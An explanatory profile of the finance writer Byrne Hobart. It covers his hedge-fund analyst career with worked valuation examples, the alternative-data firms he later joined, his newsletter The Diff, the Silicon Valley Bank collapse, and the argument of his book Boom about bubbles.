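# Byrne Hobart: finance writer, founder of The Diff and co-author of Boom

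## Who is Byrne Hobart, and how did he become an investment analyst?

Byrne Hobart is an American writer and investor. He founded The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology whose readers include hedge fund managers, startup founders and venture capitalists. He also wrote *Boom* (2024), a book about financial bubbles, with Tobias Huber. He came to writing from investment research. From 2012 to 2014 he was an analyst at SAC Capital, a hedge fund (a private investment fund that can bet on prices falling as well as rising), and he later worked for two firms that sold research to hedge funds.

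Nearly every date in Hobart's early career comes from *Byrne Hobart, the unlikely oracle* (2023), a profile that the financial technology company Mercury published on its blog after interviewing him. His author page at The Diff also lists Yahoo, SAC and the startup 21.co, and it names the two research firms, but it gives no years.

### From a first share to SAC Capital

Hobart grew up in St. Louis, where he went to a Jesuit high school. He traces his interest in markets to *The Westing Game*, a children's mystery by Ellen Raskin in which a character plays the stock market. He read it at ten, in the mid-1990s, when the dot-com boom was starting and people often talked about stocks. At eleven he bought his first stock, Southern Union Gas, and at thirteen he opened a brokerage account. By high school he was taking short write-ups of his ideas to quarterly meetings with a stockbroker. "They weren't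 very good, but I'd bring them," he told Mercury. He liked that investors in the market turn out to be right or wrong, no matter who disagreed with them at the time.

Hobart had a full scholarship to Arizona State University but left at 18 without a degree. He wanted to be a hedge fund analyst and thought he would get there sooner by moving to New York. It took longer than he hoped. He arrived in 2006 and spent the next several years in online marketing, at digital advertising agencies and at Yahoo, where he built the strategy for getting its news, sports and finance pages to appear high in search results. At some point he also became a chartered financial analyst, as the podcast host Nathan Barry introduces him in *021* (2021). Candidates earn this investment analysis qualification through a series of exams and work experience.

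In 2012 a friend put Hobart in touch with a hiring manager at SAC Capital, now Point72. The manager hesitated over his unusual background but hired him. After he began writing in earnest in 2018, Hobart published an essay on Medium about how a hedge fund hired him without an undergraduate degree. In *Byrne Hobart*, an interview with the essayist Rohit, he suggested an approach for outsiders that doesn't require connections, which is to write stock pitches in the form a fund would expect and publish them online. Some readers will copy a good pitch, he said, but others will try to hire the person who wrote it.

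### What a hedge fund analyst does

At SAC, Hobart mostly covered internet companies: Shutterfly, Vistaprint, Ancestry.com, WebMD, and sometimes Google and Amazon. He told Auren Hoffman, who hosts a podcast about data, that he had worked at a long-short fund trading mainly internet, media and telecom shares, and had also analysed airlines at one point.

In equity research, an analyst studies a company, judges whether its shares are worth more or less than they cost, and pitches the idea to a portfolio manager, who decides whether to trade. A long-short fund buys shares it expects to rise and sells short those it expects to fall, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price drops. In Moontower's *Excerpts From Byrne Hobart on Hedge Funds, VC, and Finding Alpha*, a set of notes on a podcast interview, Hobart traces this design to Alfred Winslow Jones's first hedge fund, which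 charged clients according to performance and tried not to depend on the whole market going up.

The job is hard because a share price already reflects what most investors believe. Finding that a company is well run doesn't help an analyst if everyone else thinks so too. So Hobart had to work out what most investors thought of a company and then form a variant view, meaning a reasoned disagreement with them. He told Mercury that a finished idea came down to the current price, what the price should be, why there is a gap, and what would close it.

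Lantern, an invented company, sells a recipe app for $10 a month and has 20 million shares, which trade at $40 each. Investors expect it to have 2.0 million subscribers next year and to make a profit of $40 million, or $2 a share, so they are paying 20 times expected earnings.

The analyst expects 2.1 million subscribers. Each extra one pays $120 a year and costs about $20 to serve, so another 100,000 would add $10 million to profit (leaving tax aside). Total profit would then be $50 million, or $2.50 a share, and at the same multiple of 20 the share price should be $50.

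The analyst has to explain why other investors would have missed this. Suppose cancellations jumped last quarter and most investors assume they will stay high, but the analyst has found that nearly all the cancellations came from people who joined on a one-off free trial and have now left. This is the variant view, and the idea depends on it. If the analyst can't explain the gap, the $50 is probably wrong.

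Finally, Lantern will publish new subscriber numbers in six weeks. If they point to 2.1 million, other analysts will raise their forecasts and buyers will bid the price up. Investors call such an event a catalyst. Without one, a cheap share can stay cheap for years, tying up the fund's money.

Hobart also had to put a confidence interval around his view, which can change the expected return a lot. Suppose the analyst sees a 60 percent chance that the shares reach $50 and a 40 percent chance that they drop to $34. The average outcome is then 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $34 = $43.60, which is 9 percent above today's price, compared with the 25 percent gain suggested in the pitch.

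The same steps can be used to bet that a stock will fall. An analyst who expected only 1.9 million subscribers would forecast a profit of $30 million, or $1.50 a share, and a price of $30. The fund could borrow Lantern shares, sell them at $40, buy them back at $30 and keep the $10 difference, less the cost of borrowing. But if the price rose to $70, the fund would lose $30 a share. Its potential loss is unlimited because the price could keep rising, while someone who bought at $40 could lose at most $40 a share.

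Short sellers can also be right about the facts and still lose money. Hobart gave Rohit the example of the early days of Covid-19. An investor who took the disease seriously in January 2020 had to bet that it would spread, that the public would start to care, and that governments would fail to contain it quickly. If governments had contained it, Hobart guessed, a bet against the market might have made 2 percent for a few days before prices recovered. Government spending and looser monetary policy then offset much of the damage, so a short seller who stayed in the trade too long ended up betting against a recovery. In terms of the four parts, such an investor had a good case for a lower price but a much weaker one for what would cause the drop and when.

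Lantern's shares might rise just because all technology shares rose, and the fund's clients could have had that gain from a cheap index fund. So the fund might buy $1 million of Lantern and sell short $1 million of similar companies. If the similar companies then fall 10 percent and Lantern falls only 2 percent, the fund loses $20,000 on Lantern and gains $100,000 on the others, for a profit of $80,000. Hobart made the same point with Nvidia in a conversation with the writer Patrick McKenzie, *Writing the first draft of financial history with Byrne Hobart*. A fund that buys Nvidia and shorts enough other large, fast-growing technology companies makes money only if it knew something about Nvidia in particular.

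Funds apply this arithmetic to people as well. Hobart said that when an analyst has beaten the market by five points a year, a fund may attribute 5.5 points to luck and minus 0.5 to skill. The luck could be a first job at a technology fund during a technology boom. He concluded that hedge funds are increasingly "a method of measuring investment skill masquerading as an asset class". He allowed that spotting a broad trend by instinct and trading it well has some value, even if a regression would not count it as skill.

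### 21.co, 7Park Data and M Science

SAC laid Hobart off in 2014 when it restructured his team. He applied only to hedge funds at first, but then became interested in a job at 21.co, a Bitcoin startup led by Balaji Srinivasan, who later became chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Hobart moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and led 21.co's marketing and business development, often working directly with Srinivasan.

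He most likely started at 21 Inc. in 2014 or 2015. Srinivasan (2015) presented the company to the public in *21* in March 2015, about 21 months after co-founding it. According to Stratechery's *21 Inc. and the Future of Bitcoin*, the company announced $116 million in funding that month, even as the price of a bitcoin was falling from $1,242 in December 2013 to $238.

Hobart then returned to New York and to research. Mercury mentions only "a few more analyst roles" at this stage, but Hobart's own page lists 7Park Data and M Science. He told Barry that after SAC he worked for research providers whose customers were hedge funds. The sources don't give exact years for either job, only that both came after 21.co and before the newsletter became his living.

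Both firms dealt in alternative data, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) defines as information from outside traditional sources such as company filings, press releases and analyst reports. Its examples include card transactions, satellite images and mobile phone data. M Science, which belonged to the investment bank Jefferies, was one of the earliest sellers. 7Park, founded in New York in 2012, turned raw records such as card payments into research that funds could use.

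This works well for a company like Lantern. Suppose a data firm has anonymised payment records for a panel of cardholders, and 19,000 of them were paying Lantern when the company last reported 1.9 million subscribers. Each paying panel member then represents about 100 subscribers. If 21,000 are paying now, the firm can estimate 2.1 million subscribers weeks before Lantern publishes its figure. The estimate will be off if the panel differs from Lantern's customers as a whole, for instance by having too few people who pay through an app store. Hedge funds had long mined card records for ideas, as Fortune (2019) noted in an article on another data firm, Second Measure. Such a firm added value by sorting the many transactions into trends.

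Some sources are much cruder. A shop that numbers its receipts in sequence reveals how many orders it takes. If an order on the first of March is number 500,000 and one on the first of April is number 560,000, the shop took 60,000 orders in between. Hobart told McKenzie that investors have made a lot of money this way, and that some have worked out the formula behind scrambled receipt numbers. Other investors use scrapers, programs that automatically copy information from websites, to count things like available restaurant tables. Hobart pointed out that if a scraper breaks for a week, that week's data are lost for good and the analyst has to estimate them.

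7Park Data had roughly 130 financial clients at the end of 2018, including Citadel and Coatue, according to Business Insider's *PE shop Vista Equity Partners paid $100 million for 7Park*. These clients supplied about 90 percent of its revenue. All of them paid for its research reports, and a hedge fund could cancel with little notice. When the private equity firm Vista bought the company that December, 7Park's press release led with "data analytics software", the direction Vista wanted for the company. 7Park stopped supplying data to investors in January 2021, as Insider (2021) reported.

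An analyst's good finding at SAC belonged to SAC, but 7Park, as a research firm, could sell the same report to dozens of competing funds, and an insight that dozens of funds share is no longer much of a variant view. Hobart told McKenzie something similar: if a group of investors loses a certain sum each year through a predictable mistake, and the funds exploiting it are together trying to make twice that sum, the opposite trade starts to make sense. The problem has probably got worse since, as 90 percent of respondents to the Lowenstein Sandler survey were using alternative data in 2025, up from 62 percent two years earlier.

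### The habits he took from the work

Hobart stresses learning the other side's case above any other habit. He told Barry that an analyst deciding whether to buy a share needs to know who is selling it and why, because the people who disagree have the most to teach. He reproduces the opposing argument before looking for what it misses.

His example was Netflix. Its critics thought it would have to keep spending more on original programmes just to keep up with its rivals. Its supporters answered that Netflix could spread the cost of each programme over more subscribers and raise prices over time, and that heavy spending might scare off competitors. An analyst can model this dispute by asking what happens if Netflix makes five times as many films, and how much more subscribers will pay in the United States and in a far poorer country.

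Hobart thinks the habit carries over to politics, though less neatly. He cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people weigh moral concerns differently, so someone who cares mainly about preventing harm may think an opponent who also values authority wants to hurt people. Investors mostly avoid this misunderstanding because they all want to make money. When an investor refuses to own a tobacco company on principle, the argument ends quickly, without any dispute over the profit forecast.

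He also credits the industry with a strong interest in the truth, because a portfolio manager stands to lose money if a pitch is wrong. That is fair, but Hobart also told Barry that investors have a reason to share an insight once they have made the trade, because other people's trades set the price. This gives them an incentive to persuade, so an outsider who hears the pitch then has more reason to be cautious than the manager who heard it first.

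Analysts should apply the same suspicion to themselves by asking the question Hobart described to McKenzie: "why do I deserve to be right about this?" Sometimes the answer is that they did more work, such as calling eight companies that buy a lot of computer chips when another analyst called only five.

His favorite part of the job was having to become an expert within days on something he had not heard of the week before. He starts with a company's prospectus or annual report, which shows how the company wants investors to see it. He then talks to someone in the industry as early as he can to correct his misconceptions. He said, for example, that an "AI-powered" customer service platform may turn out to be 7,000 people in the Philippines.

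He disliked having to ration his time. He told Hoffman that in a given year an analyst might see ten ways the world was changing, have time to understand three, and have to hope they were the right three. He always wanted to spend more time understanding such changes, and writing the newsletter later let him do that full time.

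## How did The Diff start, and how does it work?

Hobart started The Diff mainly to promote his other writing. He had written online on and off for about ten years, and from 2018 he published in earnest on Medium, a site where anyone can post essays. He covered topics such as the economics of baby boomers and WeWork's plan to go public. According to Mercury, he found it easier to meet interesting people by writing than by networking in person, and he hoped some of them would point him to interesting jobs. Substack, which sends out newsletters and collects subscriptions for their writers, then asked him to publish there.

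In early 2020 the newsletter had about 1,200 readers, most of them employees of technology companies and startups. Hobart was living on freelance writing and consulting, and he feared that Covid-19 would hurt every kind of business, including his own. He began charging for the newsletter that February. He had guessed in a spreadsheet that it might bring in a third of his earnings, and he liked that subscriptions, unlike freelance fees, recur. By June it was earning more than his other work. He told Barry that he should have expected this, because young technology companies tend to get nearly all their revenue from the one product that works.

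The free edition of 6 November 2020 went to 16,308 subscribers, 136 more than a week before. By November 2023, Mercury was putting the readership above 50,000, and the homepage where Hobart advertises the newsletter still listed "50,000+" in December 2026. This could mean that growth stopped or that nobody updated the page. These appear to be the publisher's own counts, and none of them shows how many readers pay.

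Hobart has since taken the newsletter off Substack and hosts it himself. He most likely moved it between August 2022, when the issue *Understanding Jane Street* still had Substack's layout, and November 2023, when Mercury described the site as self-hosted.

### What goes into an issue

The Diff is named after diff, a Unix command that compares two files and shows only the differences. Hobart tries to do the same with the news, leaving out what his readers already know and keeping what has changed. He calls a lasting change of direction an inflection. He aims to follow the companies and trends that will matter more over the next five years.

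When Barry asked him for a turning point that people had not yet absorbed, Hobart chose computer chips. With each generation, fewer companies could make the most advanced chips, until only factories in Taiwan and South Korea were left. An analyst can treat an industry with dozens of suppliers statistically, but Hobart said that when there are only two, it matters who runs them and what those people want. He said China's claim to Taiwan also matters a great deal.

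An issue of The Diff has one essay of around 1,000 words, followed by about half a dozen short comments on news stories. In January 2021, Hobart was promising three issues a week and usually writing five, but he was considering dropping to four to make time for a book. The schedule is now four issues a week, with one full issue free and three for paying members. He writes about half a million words a year.

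Most of the work is reading. Hobart told Barry that he followed roughly a hundred sites through RSS, a format that gathers their new articles in one place. He also tried to read the business section of a major paper from each of the ten largest economies, because a local story can become international within a week. He read trade publications on chips, advertising and pensions as well.

Some of Hobart's essays start when he notices the same thing happening several times. For example, he saw several retail chains start advertising businesses, and worked out that they had detailed records of what people bought in person but sold relatively little online, so selling ads was a way to make money from the records. He also regularly gets essays from companies about to go public, since their filings often give outsiders a first look at whether each sale makes money.

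He also likes economic models that are wrong in informative ways. One of his early favourites concerned how fast to use up a finite resource. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80 and money earns 5 percent a year. An owner should leave the oil in the ground only if next year's price is likely to exceed $84. A dictator who sees a one in five chance of losing power within the year needs an expected price of $105, because he has only a four in five chance of collecting it. The model therefore predicts that unstable governments pump faster. But Venezuela had an unstable government and could barely pump at all, and Hobart finds such failures as useful as the prediction.

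He avoids some big stories because other people will cover them better. He told McKenzie that he tends to leave legal questions to Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist who trained as a lawyer, and the workings of payment systems to McKenzie. He sometimes imagines his reader as a graduate student studying the 2020s a hundred years from now.

### How one of the essays runs

*Big Tech Sees Like a State* (2020) shows how Hobart builds an argument. He borrows the idea of "legibility" from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. A government can tax or conscript people only if it can identify them, so it gives them fixed names and addresses and makes them use standard weights and a common currency.

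Hobart begins with Scott's objection that legibility overrides metis, Scott's term for the practical knowledge that people build up in one place. A traditional farm with mixed crops may feed a family well and resist pests, but it produces little that a government can tax. Officials prefer large rectangular fields of a single crop, which have often yielded less. The Soviet Union got its grain by forcing farmers into collectives, and millions of people starved.

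He then asks why so few people leave highly legible countries for informal ones, while many go the other way. He answers that legible systems can do things at scale that local knowledge can't. A factory needs uniform parts and workers who arrive on time, and a railway needs every town to agree on the time. Theory can also reach beyond experience, as when physicists in the 1930s were confident that an atomic bomb was possible.

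He thinks technology companies now impose more legibility than anyone else. Facebook gives each user a unique identifier, and Amazon makes sellers describe their goods in a standard way. This helps customers and lets the companies collect something like a tax. Suppose a seller earns $10 on each sale, and one in twenty people who click on its advertisement buys. A click is worth 50 cents to the seller. If several similar sellers bid for the same space, the price of a click will rise towards 50 cents, and the platform will get most of their profit.

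Hobart ends by arguing that once these companies have enough orderly data, they hand decisions to machine learning systems that find their own patterns. He doubts that anyone at Google could explain why one site ranks fourth for a given search and another fifth. After making the world legible, the companies used that data to build a system that relies on something like metis, except that no person has the knowledge.

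I think the weakest link is migration, though Hobart leans on it only briefly.

People move to the United States or Western Europe for higher wages and safety, and legibility is only one possible cause of either. The comparison with taxes also has limits, because a seller can leave Amazon more easily than a citizen can leave a country.

### The subscription business

Hobart set his first price, $15 a month, by copying Sinocism, a newsletter on China that he thought offered similar depth. He raised it to $20 a month, or $220 a year, after giving readers two weeks' notice and sending the free list a deliberately bombastic sales letter. One person unsubscribed and complained that the letter was too salesy. Hobart had promised existing subscribers that they would keep the old price, but then couldn't find the page where Substack confirmed this, so for a while he expected to send hundreds of people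 $5 each every month. These prices date from around 2021, and the homepage in December 2026 describes membership without giving a price.

Hobart told Barry that about 92 percent of new subscribers stayed after the first month. If 8 percent left every month, 37 out of 100 would remain after a year. He said later months were better. If losses fell to 3 percent a month after the first, 66 would remain. The paid newsletter was then less than a year old, so he didn't yet know how many annual subscribers would renew.

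The number Hobart watched most closely was how many paying readers opened each issue, because people usually stop reading before they cancel. If a subscriber from a financial technology company stopped clicking, he would check whether he had neglected that subject. Readers who canceled often told him there was too much to read.

Subscribers can forward paid issues, but this doesn't worry Hobart. A forwarded issue comes from someone who knows the recipient's interests and evidently thinks the newsletter is worth paying for. Repeatedly asking a friend for paid articles is also embarrassing. Hobart subscribed to The Information, a technology news site, when he was halfway through texting a friend to ask for yet another article. He expected some organised piracy but thought it would attract few people who would otherwise pay.

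He made a more general case about price to the pseudonymous blogger Applied Divinity Studies, in *Byrne Hobart On Finance And Culture*. Someone who earns $1 million a year and works 60 hours a week makes about $333 an hour. An hour a day on newsletters, over 250 working days, takes about $83,000 worth of this person's time, while a year of The Diff costs $220. A rival at half the price would save them $110, which they earn in 20 minutes, so wasting 20 minutes of their time over the year would cancel the saving.

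This argument is strongest for readers who would otherwise be earning money. Hobart said in the same interview that some people read The Diff over lunch, and an hour of lunch is not worth $333 to an employer. But the argument still holds at much lower incomes. For someone who values an hour at $30, the same habit costs $7,500 a year.

By the same argument, he could charge far more. He said he would raise the price over time but didn't want to lose students, new founders and independent researchers, because readers with unusual backgrounds send him ideas for essays. He preferred to offer them discounts and earn money from the audience in other ways, such as recruiting.

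### Silicon Valley Bank

Hobart also writes Capital Gains, a sister newsletter that explains finance concepts readers may not have been taught. One piece covers book value, which is the value of a company's assets in its accounts, minus what it owes. In February 2023 Hobart applied this idea to Silicon Valley Bank, and a few weeks later some people were blaming him for its collapse.

The bank served about half of American venture-backed technology and life science companies. Its deposits rose from $102 billion to $189 billion during the 2021 boom, and it put much of the money into long-term mortgage bonds issued by US government agencies. These were very unlikely to default, but they yielded only 1.64 percent, Kinder, McCrum and colleagues (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers*. When interest rates rise,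 old bonds lose value because new ones pay more. If a ten-year bond cost $100 and pays $1.64 a year, a buyer who can get $4 a year from a new $100 bond will offer only about $81 for it.

To mark an asset to market is to value it at what it would sell for today, not at what was paid for it. Banks don't have to do this with bonds they intend to hold until they mature. So Silicon Valley Bank listed its bonds at their cost of $91 billion, although they would have sold for $76 billion. At the end of 2022 it had assets of $212 billion and liabilities of $196 billion, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. That left $16 billion of equity, the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors do. Marking the bonds to market almost wipes it out:

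$16 billion − ($91 billion − $76 billion) = $1 billion

Hobart did this subtraction after seeing the Financial Times headline. He told Mercury that he first assumed he had made a mistake, because when a company is insolvent, people other than short sellers are usually talking about it. He couldn't find one. On 23 February he tweeted that the bank had been "technically insolvent last quarter" and was now "levered 185:1" (Mollman, 2023, *The first social media bank run?*). That ratio means $185 of assets for each dollar of equity, which implies equity of about $1.1 billion.

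He did not expect a run. He reasoned that a bank can wait for its bonds to mature and repay in full as long as depositors have "a good reason not to flee". If they do flee, the bank has to find cash. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes accounting rules under which a bank that sells some of its held-to-maturity bonds generally has to mark all of them to market. Selling even a tenth of the portfolio could therefore have brought the whole $15 billion loss into the accounts. The bank's safety depended on its customers' confidence, and many of them held far more than federal deposit insurance covered.

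Hobart quoted and described his February piece in *Financial Institutions and Franchise Value*, The Diff's free issue of 13 March. He had estimated how big a run would have to be to damage the bank, and had presumed that the bank would raise equity if one started. He had also noticed that its deposits and its bonds were both vulnerable to higher interest rates. Unprofitable startups would find it harder to raise money, so they would draw down their deposits just as the bonds were losing value.

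In the February piece, Hobart also disclosed that he was short the bank's shares, so he stood to gain if his readers panicked. He closed the position early, when he saw news that the bank was raising capital. On 9 March customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits at the end of the previous year, and regulators shut the bank the next day.

Evan Armstrong, who wrote the business newsletter Napkin Math, suggested on 11 March that Hobart's newsletter had "potentially caused" the bank run. He said nearly every venture capitalist he knew read The Diff. In his account, it led them to watch the bank closely, and when they saw bad results they told their companies to withdraw, and the alarm then spread on Twitter. Other commentators, including Karpf, repeated the story, which is plausible. Hobart told Mercury that about half his audience works in technology, while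 the Financial Times has more readers in finance, so he may well have reached people who had missed the earlier coverage.

But warnings about the bank had started months earlier. In November 2022 the investment firm Greenoaks told its companies to be careful with deposits there, according to *Forget the 'Twitter-fueled bank run'* (Rai, Chapman and colleagues, 2023). One robotics founder heard rumours on WhatsApp in January. That month the short seller William Martin tweeted that the bank's bond losses of $15.9 billion exceeded its tangible common equity of $11.5 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. (He used September figures and a narrower measure of equity than the one above.) The Financial Times published its article on 22 February, a day before Hobart's piece, and the bank published its annual accounts on 24 February, a day after it.

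So many warnings came so close together that it's impossible to tell from the timing which one mattered. Rai and colleagues found that the panic spread mostly through phone calls and private groups, and the founders they interviewed described warnings from friends and investors. One widely forwarded message cited the bank's liquidity problems and a ratings downgrade. Armstrong's theory needs evidence that the investors who raised the alarm in March did so because they had read Hobart, but Armstrong offered only the fact that many of them subscribed. Kelly and Rose (2025), who study financial stability, criticize postmortems of that month's bank runs for rushing to judgment.

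Hobart's own explanation of the bank's failure, in The Diff's *SVB in Retrospect*, draws on the Federal Reserve's review and mostly blames managers and regulators. The bank rewarded its executives for return on equity, so they had little reason to give up profit for protection against rising interest rates, and in mid-2022 they removed some of the protection they had. Supervisors planned to downgrade the bank's rating for market risk but hadn't finished when it failed. In November 2022, the bank's managers showed the board a plan to sell some of its bonds at a loss and reinvest at higher rates, but the bank decided against it, partly because it expected investors to react very badly.

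## What did Hobart and Tobias Huber argue about bubbles?

Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that some bubbles speed up innovation. A new technology often needs many people to invest in its different parts at once, and an exaggerated shared belief in it can get them to do so. They first wrote about bubbles together in a 2019 paper, and Hobart tried out parts of the idea in The Diff before they published *Boom* in 2024.

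Huber is a writer and angel investor with a background in philosophy. He came to technology through Bitcoin and worked in a research group that studied bubbles and crashes quantitatively. His doctoral thesis was on how imitative speculation affects emerging technologies, according to *Bubbling Up*, Arena Magazine's review of *Boom*, published the day the book came out.

In 2019 Hobart read an essay by Huber on bubbles as accelerators of innovation. Hobart recalled in The Diff that a friend sent him the same essay and suggested he get in touch, but Huber wrote first and proposed working together. Hobart had already published his own piece on bubbles. In *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, a Lux Capital podcast interview with him and Huber, he said he had compared bubbles to what the philosopher Eric Voegelin called the Gnostic heresy, the attempt to create perfection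 on earth.

### "Manias and Mimesis"

*Manias and Mimesis* (Hobart and Huber, 2019) tries to explain why investors copy one another during bubbles. Newer financial models allowed for this copying but didn't explain it. Hobart and Huber drew on the literary theorist René Girard, who thought that people want things because others want them, which he called mimetic desire. For example, in the myth behind the Trojan War, three goddesses fight over a golden apple inscribed "To the fairest". None of them needs the apple, but each wants it because the other two do.

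This could explain why a rising price sometimes attracts buyers. People usually buy less coffee when its price rises, but someone who sees a colleague get rich from a share may want the share more. Buying it pushes the price up further, which makes the next person envious.

The 34-page paper applies Girard's ideas to manias from British railway shares in the 1840s to the initial coin offerings of around 2017, in which startups sold new digital tokens to the public. Hobart wondered whether the people behind these sales wanted to cash in on Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, or to be him.

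Hobart and Huber also argued that bubbles tend to leave the world easier to measure. Before the railways, "this evening" was precise enough for most journeys, but passengers changing trains had to know the time to the minute. Hobart later wrote about this "legibility" in his essay on big technology companies.

Their most debatable claim concerns scapegoats. Girard thought that communities torn apart by rival desires restore order by blaming one victim. Hobart saw the same thing in press coverage after a crash. A bubble begins as an impersonal story about technology or housing, and it ends as a story with a villain. He thought this was backwards, because a few unusual people start most bubbles, while an impersonal shortage of cash usually ends them. (Some commentators later treated Hobart himself this way, when they blamed his newsletter for the run on Silicon Valley Bank.)

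Scholars had already used Girard to explain financial crises. In *Mimesis, Scapegoating and Financial Crises*, Reveley and Singleton (2019) examined one account, which held that scapegoating reconciles workers to capitalism after a crisis. They concluded that this account explained nothing about how society carries on afterwards, but that imitation could help explain why crises happen. Their conclusion favours imitation, the part of Girard's theory that Hobart and Huber relied on most.

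### From the paper to the book

In a later essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Hobart described a bubble as "an objectively irrational shared belief in a better potential future". His example, Apple's work on the iPhone, had nothing to do with share prices. An early demonstration of the touch screen used a table-sized device, and the team kept going partly because Apple's secrecy shielded it from outsiders who would have said it couldn't be done.

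Hobart and Huber (2024) use the word "bubble" just as broadly in *Boom*, which Stripe Press published on 19 November 2024. They argue that progress has slowed, partly because of fear of risk, that big technologies need many investments at once, and that a shared, excessive belief can bring those investments about.

The economist Tyler Cowen calls this slowdown the Great Stagnation. Hobart explained it to City Journal in terms of productivity growth, the growth in output that extra labour and equipment can't account for. It was about 2 percent a year in the mid-twentieth century and has been roughly half that since about 1970. At 2 percent, the output from the same inputs doubles in 35 years, while at 1 percent it takes 70.

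Cowen argues that rich countries had already used up the easy sources of growth. Hobart partly agrees, and gives schooling as an example, since a country can find the clever children on its farms and send them to Princeton only once. But he and Huber think stagnation extends to science and also to culture, where they complain about endless remakes of *Star Wars*. They also reject Cowen's more recent view that the stagnation is ending.

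The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor believes in the Great Stagnation but thinks *Boom* would not have convinced him of it. Arena Magazine's reviewer doubted that a world with o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that was good at mathematics, was stagnant. AI has improved a lot since, which strengthens the objection, at least for technology. Hobart had seen promising productivity figures but distrusted them because short-run figures are noisy. Measured productivity can even rise at the start of a recession, because companies fire their least productive workers first.

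Hobart and Huber blame the slowdown largely on "a societal aversion to risk", in a passage reproduced in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. They see this aversion in finance, politics, education and science. They also think inflation discourages risk, since money that keeps losing value gives people less reason to invest in the future. The claim that risk aversion caused the slowdown is the least supported step in their argument. Caution may have slowed progress, but investors would also look cautious if there were few promising projects, so examples of timid behaviour don't show which explanation is right. Hobart accepts that stagnation has many causes.

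### Why everyone has to invest at once

The third step is more convincing. Hobart told Lux Capital that an engineer in 1955 might have sketched a spacesuit while another sketched a lunar lander, but neither had a market unless someone built the other. When President Kennedy set a deadline, both knew it was time to start. Cars and petrol stations depended on each other in the same way.

Suppose three firms can each spend 10 on one part of a new technology (the numbers are invented). Each gets back 15 if all three invest, and nothing otherwise. If a firm thinks that each of the others will independently invest with probability *p*, its expected profit is:

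15*p*² − 10

This is positive only if *p* is above about 82 percent. A firm that puts the chance at 70 percent expects to lose 2.65, so it stays out. If the others think the same, nothing gets built, although together they could have made a profit of 15. If a mania raises everyone's estimate to 90 percent, each firm expects to gain 2.15, so all three invest and each earns 5. With ten firms and the same payoffs, each would need to be about 96 percent sure that any given other firm would invest.

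Hobart has described this as escaping the prisoner's dilemma, and *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a spring 2025 review in The New Atlantis, makes the same comparison. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, so optimism alone doesn't help. Hobart and Huber's argument better fits what game theorists call a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. In the example above, a firm that expects the others to invest wants to invest too, so the firms lack only confidence.

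Hobart and Huber's example from computing is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Microsoft wrote software too demanding for existing computers, and Intel designed chips more powerful than existing software needed, each trusting the other to deliver on time. They conclude that the prediction was partly self-fulfilling.

Bayesian Investor calls this mostly false and points to Wright's law, the observation that costs fall as manufacturers produce more and gain experience. On that view, chips would have improved without any shared prophecy. But the two explanations can overlap, because manufacturers gain that experience only if they expect enough demand to justify building the factories.

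### Inflection and mean-reversion bubbles

Hobart and Huber defend only some bubbles. In an inflection bubble, investors decide that "the future will be meaningfully different from the past". Amazon's early investors, for example, were betting on a shop with unlimited shelf space, not a slightly better bookshop. In a mean-reversion bubble, investors expect present trends to continue. Prices rise above their historical average without good reason, as American house prices did before 2008, and then fall back.

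Huber told Lux Capital that this second kind often involves debt, which makes it more destructive. Someone who buys a $200,000 house with $20,000 of savings and a $180,000 loan loses all the savings if the price falls by 10 percent. If the buyer or the lender then has to sell, prices fall further and other borrowers get into trouble. Someone who puts $20,000 of savings into technology shares can also lose all of it, but no lender forces a sale.

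Hobart and Huber's idea of a bubble also includes filter bubbles, in which a group cuts itself off from outside opinion. Their examples range from Moderna, which pursued an mRNA vaccine when most experts thought it impractical in the short term, to the QAnon conspiracy theory.

### Two of the book's cases

Hobart and Huber include the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, among their examples even though it had no share price. They do so because fear of a German bomb concentrated money and talent on one goal and a deadline. The White House had learned that Germany was restricting exports from mines in Czechoslovakia, many of which contained uranium.

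Nobody knew which bomb design would work or how to get enough of the right material, so the project tried several methods at once in plants around the country. Some failed, but enough worked to produce a test bomb and two different designs that the United States used in the war. If each of three methods had an independent 40 percent chance of success, trying all three instead of one would cut the chance of failure from 60 percent to about 22 percent. Hobart thinks a smaller budget might have paid for the wrong method and led to congressional hearings on how physicists had tricked the government.

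This is good evidence for running experiments in parallel but weak evidence for bubbles, because a government with a wartime budget could pay for every part itself and didn't need thousands of overoptimistic investors. Hobart also admitted to City Journal that the builders were lucky that a bomb was physically possible.

The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is a better test of their argument. AOL, which sold internet access, mailed huge numbers of free trial disks because Yahoo was cataloguing websites and Amazon was selling more and more products online. Amazon could spend heavily because AOL and its rivals were bringing customers online. Sites funded by advertising gave people free things to read, which made internet access more valuable. Hobart and Huber say the number of internet users rose from 16 million in 1995 to 300 million in 2000. Some failed ideas were just early. Pets.com collapsed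 trying to sell dog food online, but Chewy later became worth billions in the same business.

The boom's contribution is harder to measure, because people would have gone online anyway. Danny Crichton, who interviewed Hobart and Huber for Lux Capital, thought the telecom companies could probably have waited until 2004 or 2005 to lay much of their fibre-optic cable. If so, the boom's benefit was a few years' head start, which has to be weighed against the bankruptcies.

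The fibre also complicates Hobart and Huber's distinction. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, notes that the losses on internet startups were mostly equity, while the telecom companies had borrowed heavily. So the boom's best-known physical legacy was funded largely by debt, the usual mark of a bad bubble.

### Can anyone tell a good bubble in advance?

Critics had the most trouble with the definition of a bubble. Bayesian Investor found the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because Hobart and Huber had redefined the word to help make it true. The New Atlantis found it unclear what counts as a bubble, even with several definitions, and noted how little they wrote about the Dutch tulip mania or Theranos, the blood-testing company that turned to fraud when its technology didn't work.

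Hobart and Huber start with breakthroughs and look for the bubbles behind them, which matters even if their definition holds. This approach might show that most breakthroughs began with a mania, but not how often manias produce breakthroughs, which is what an investor in the middle of one needs to know.

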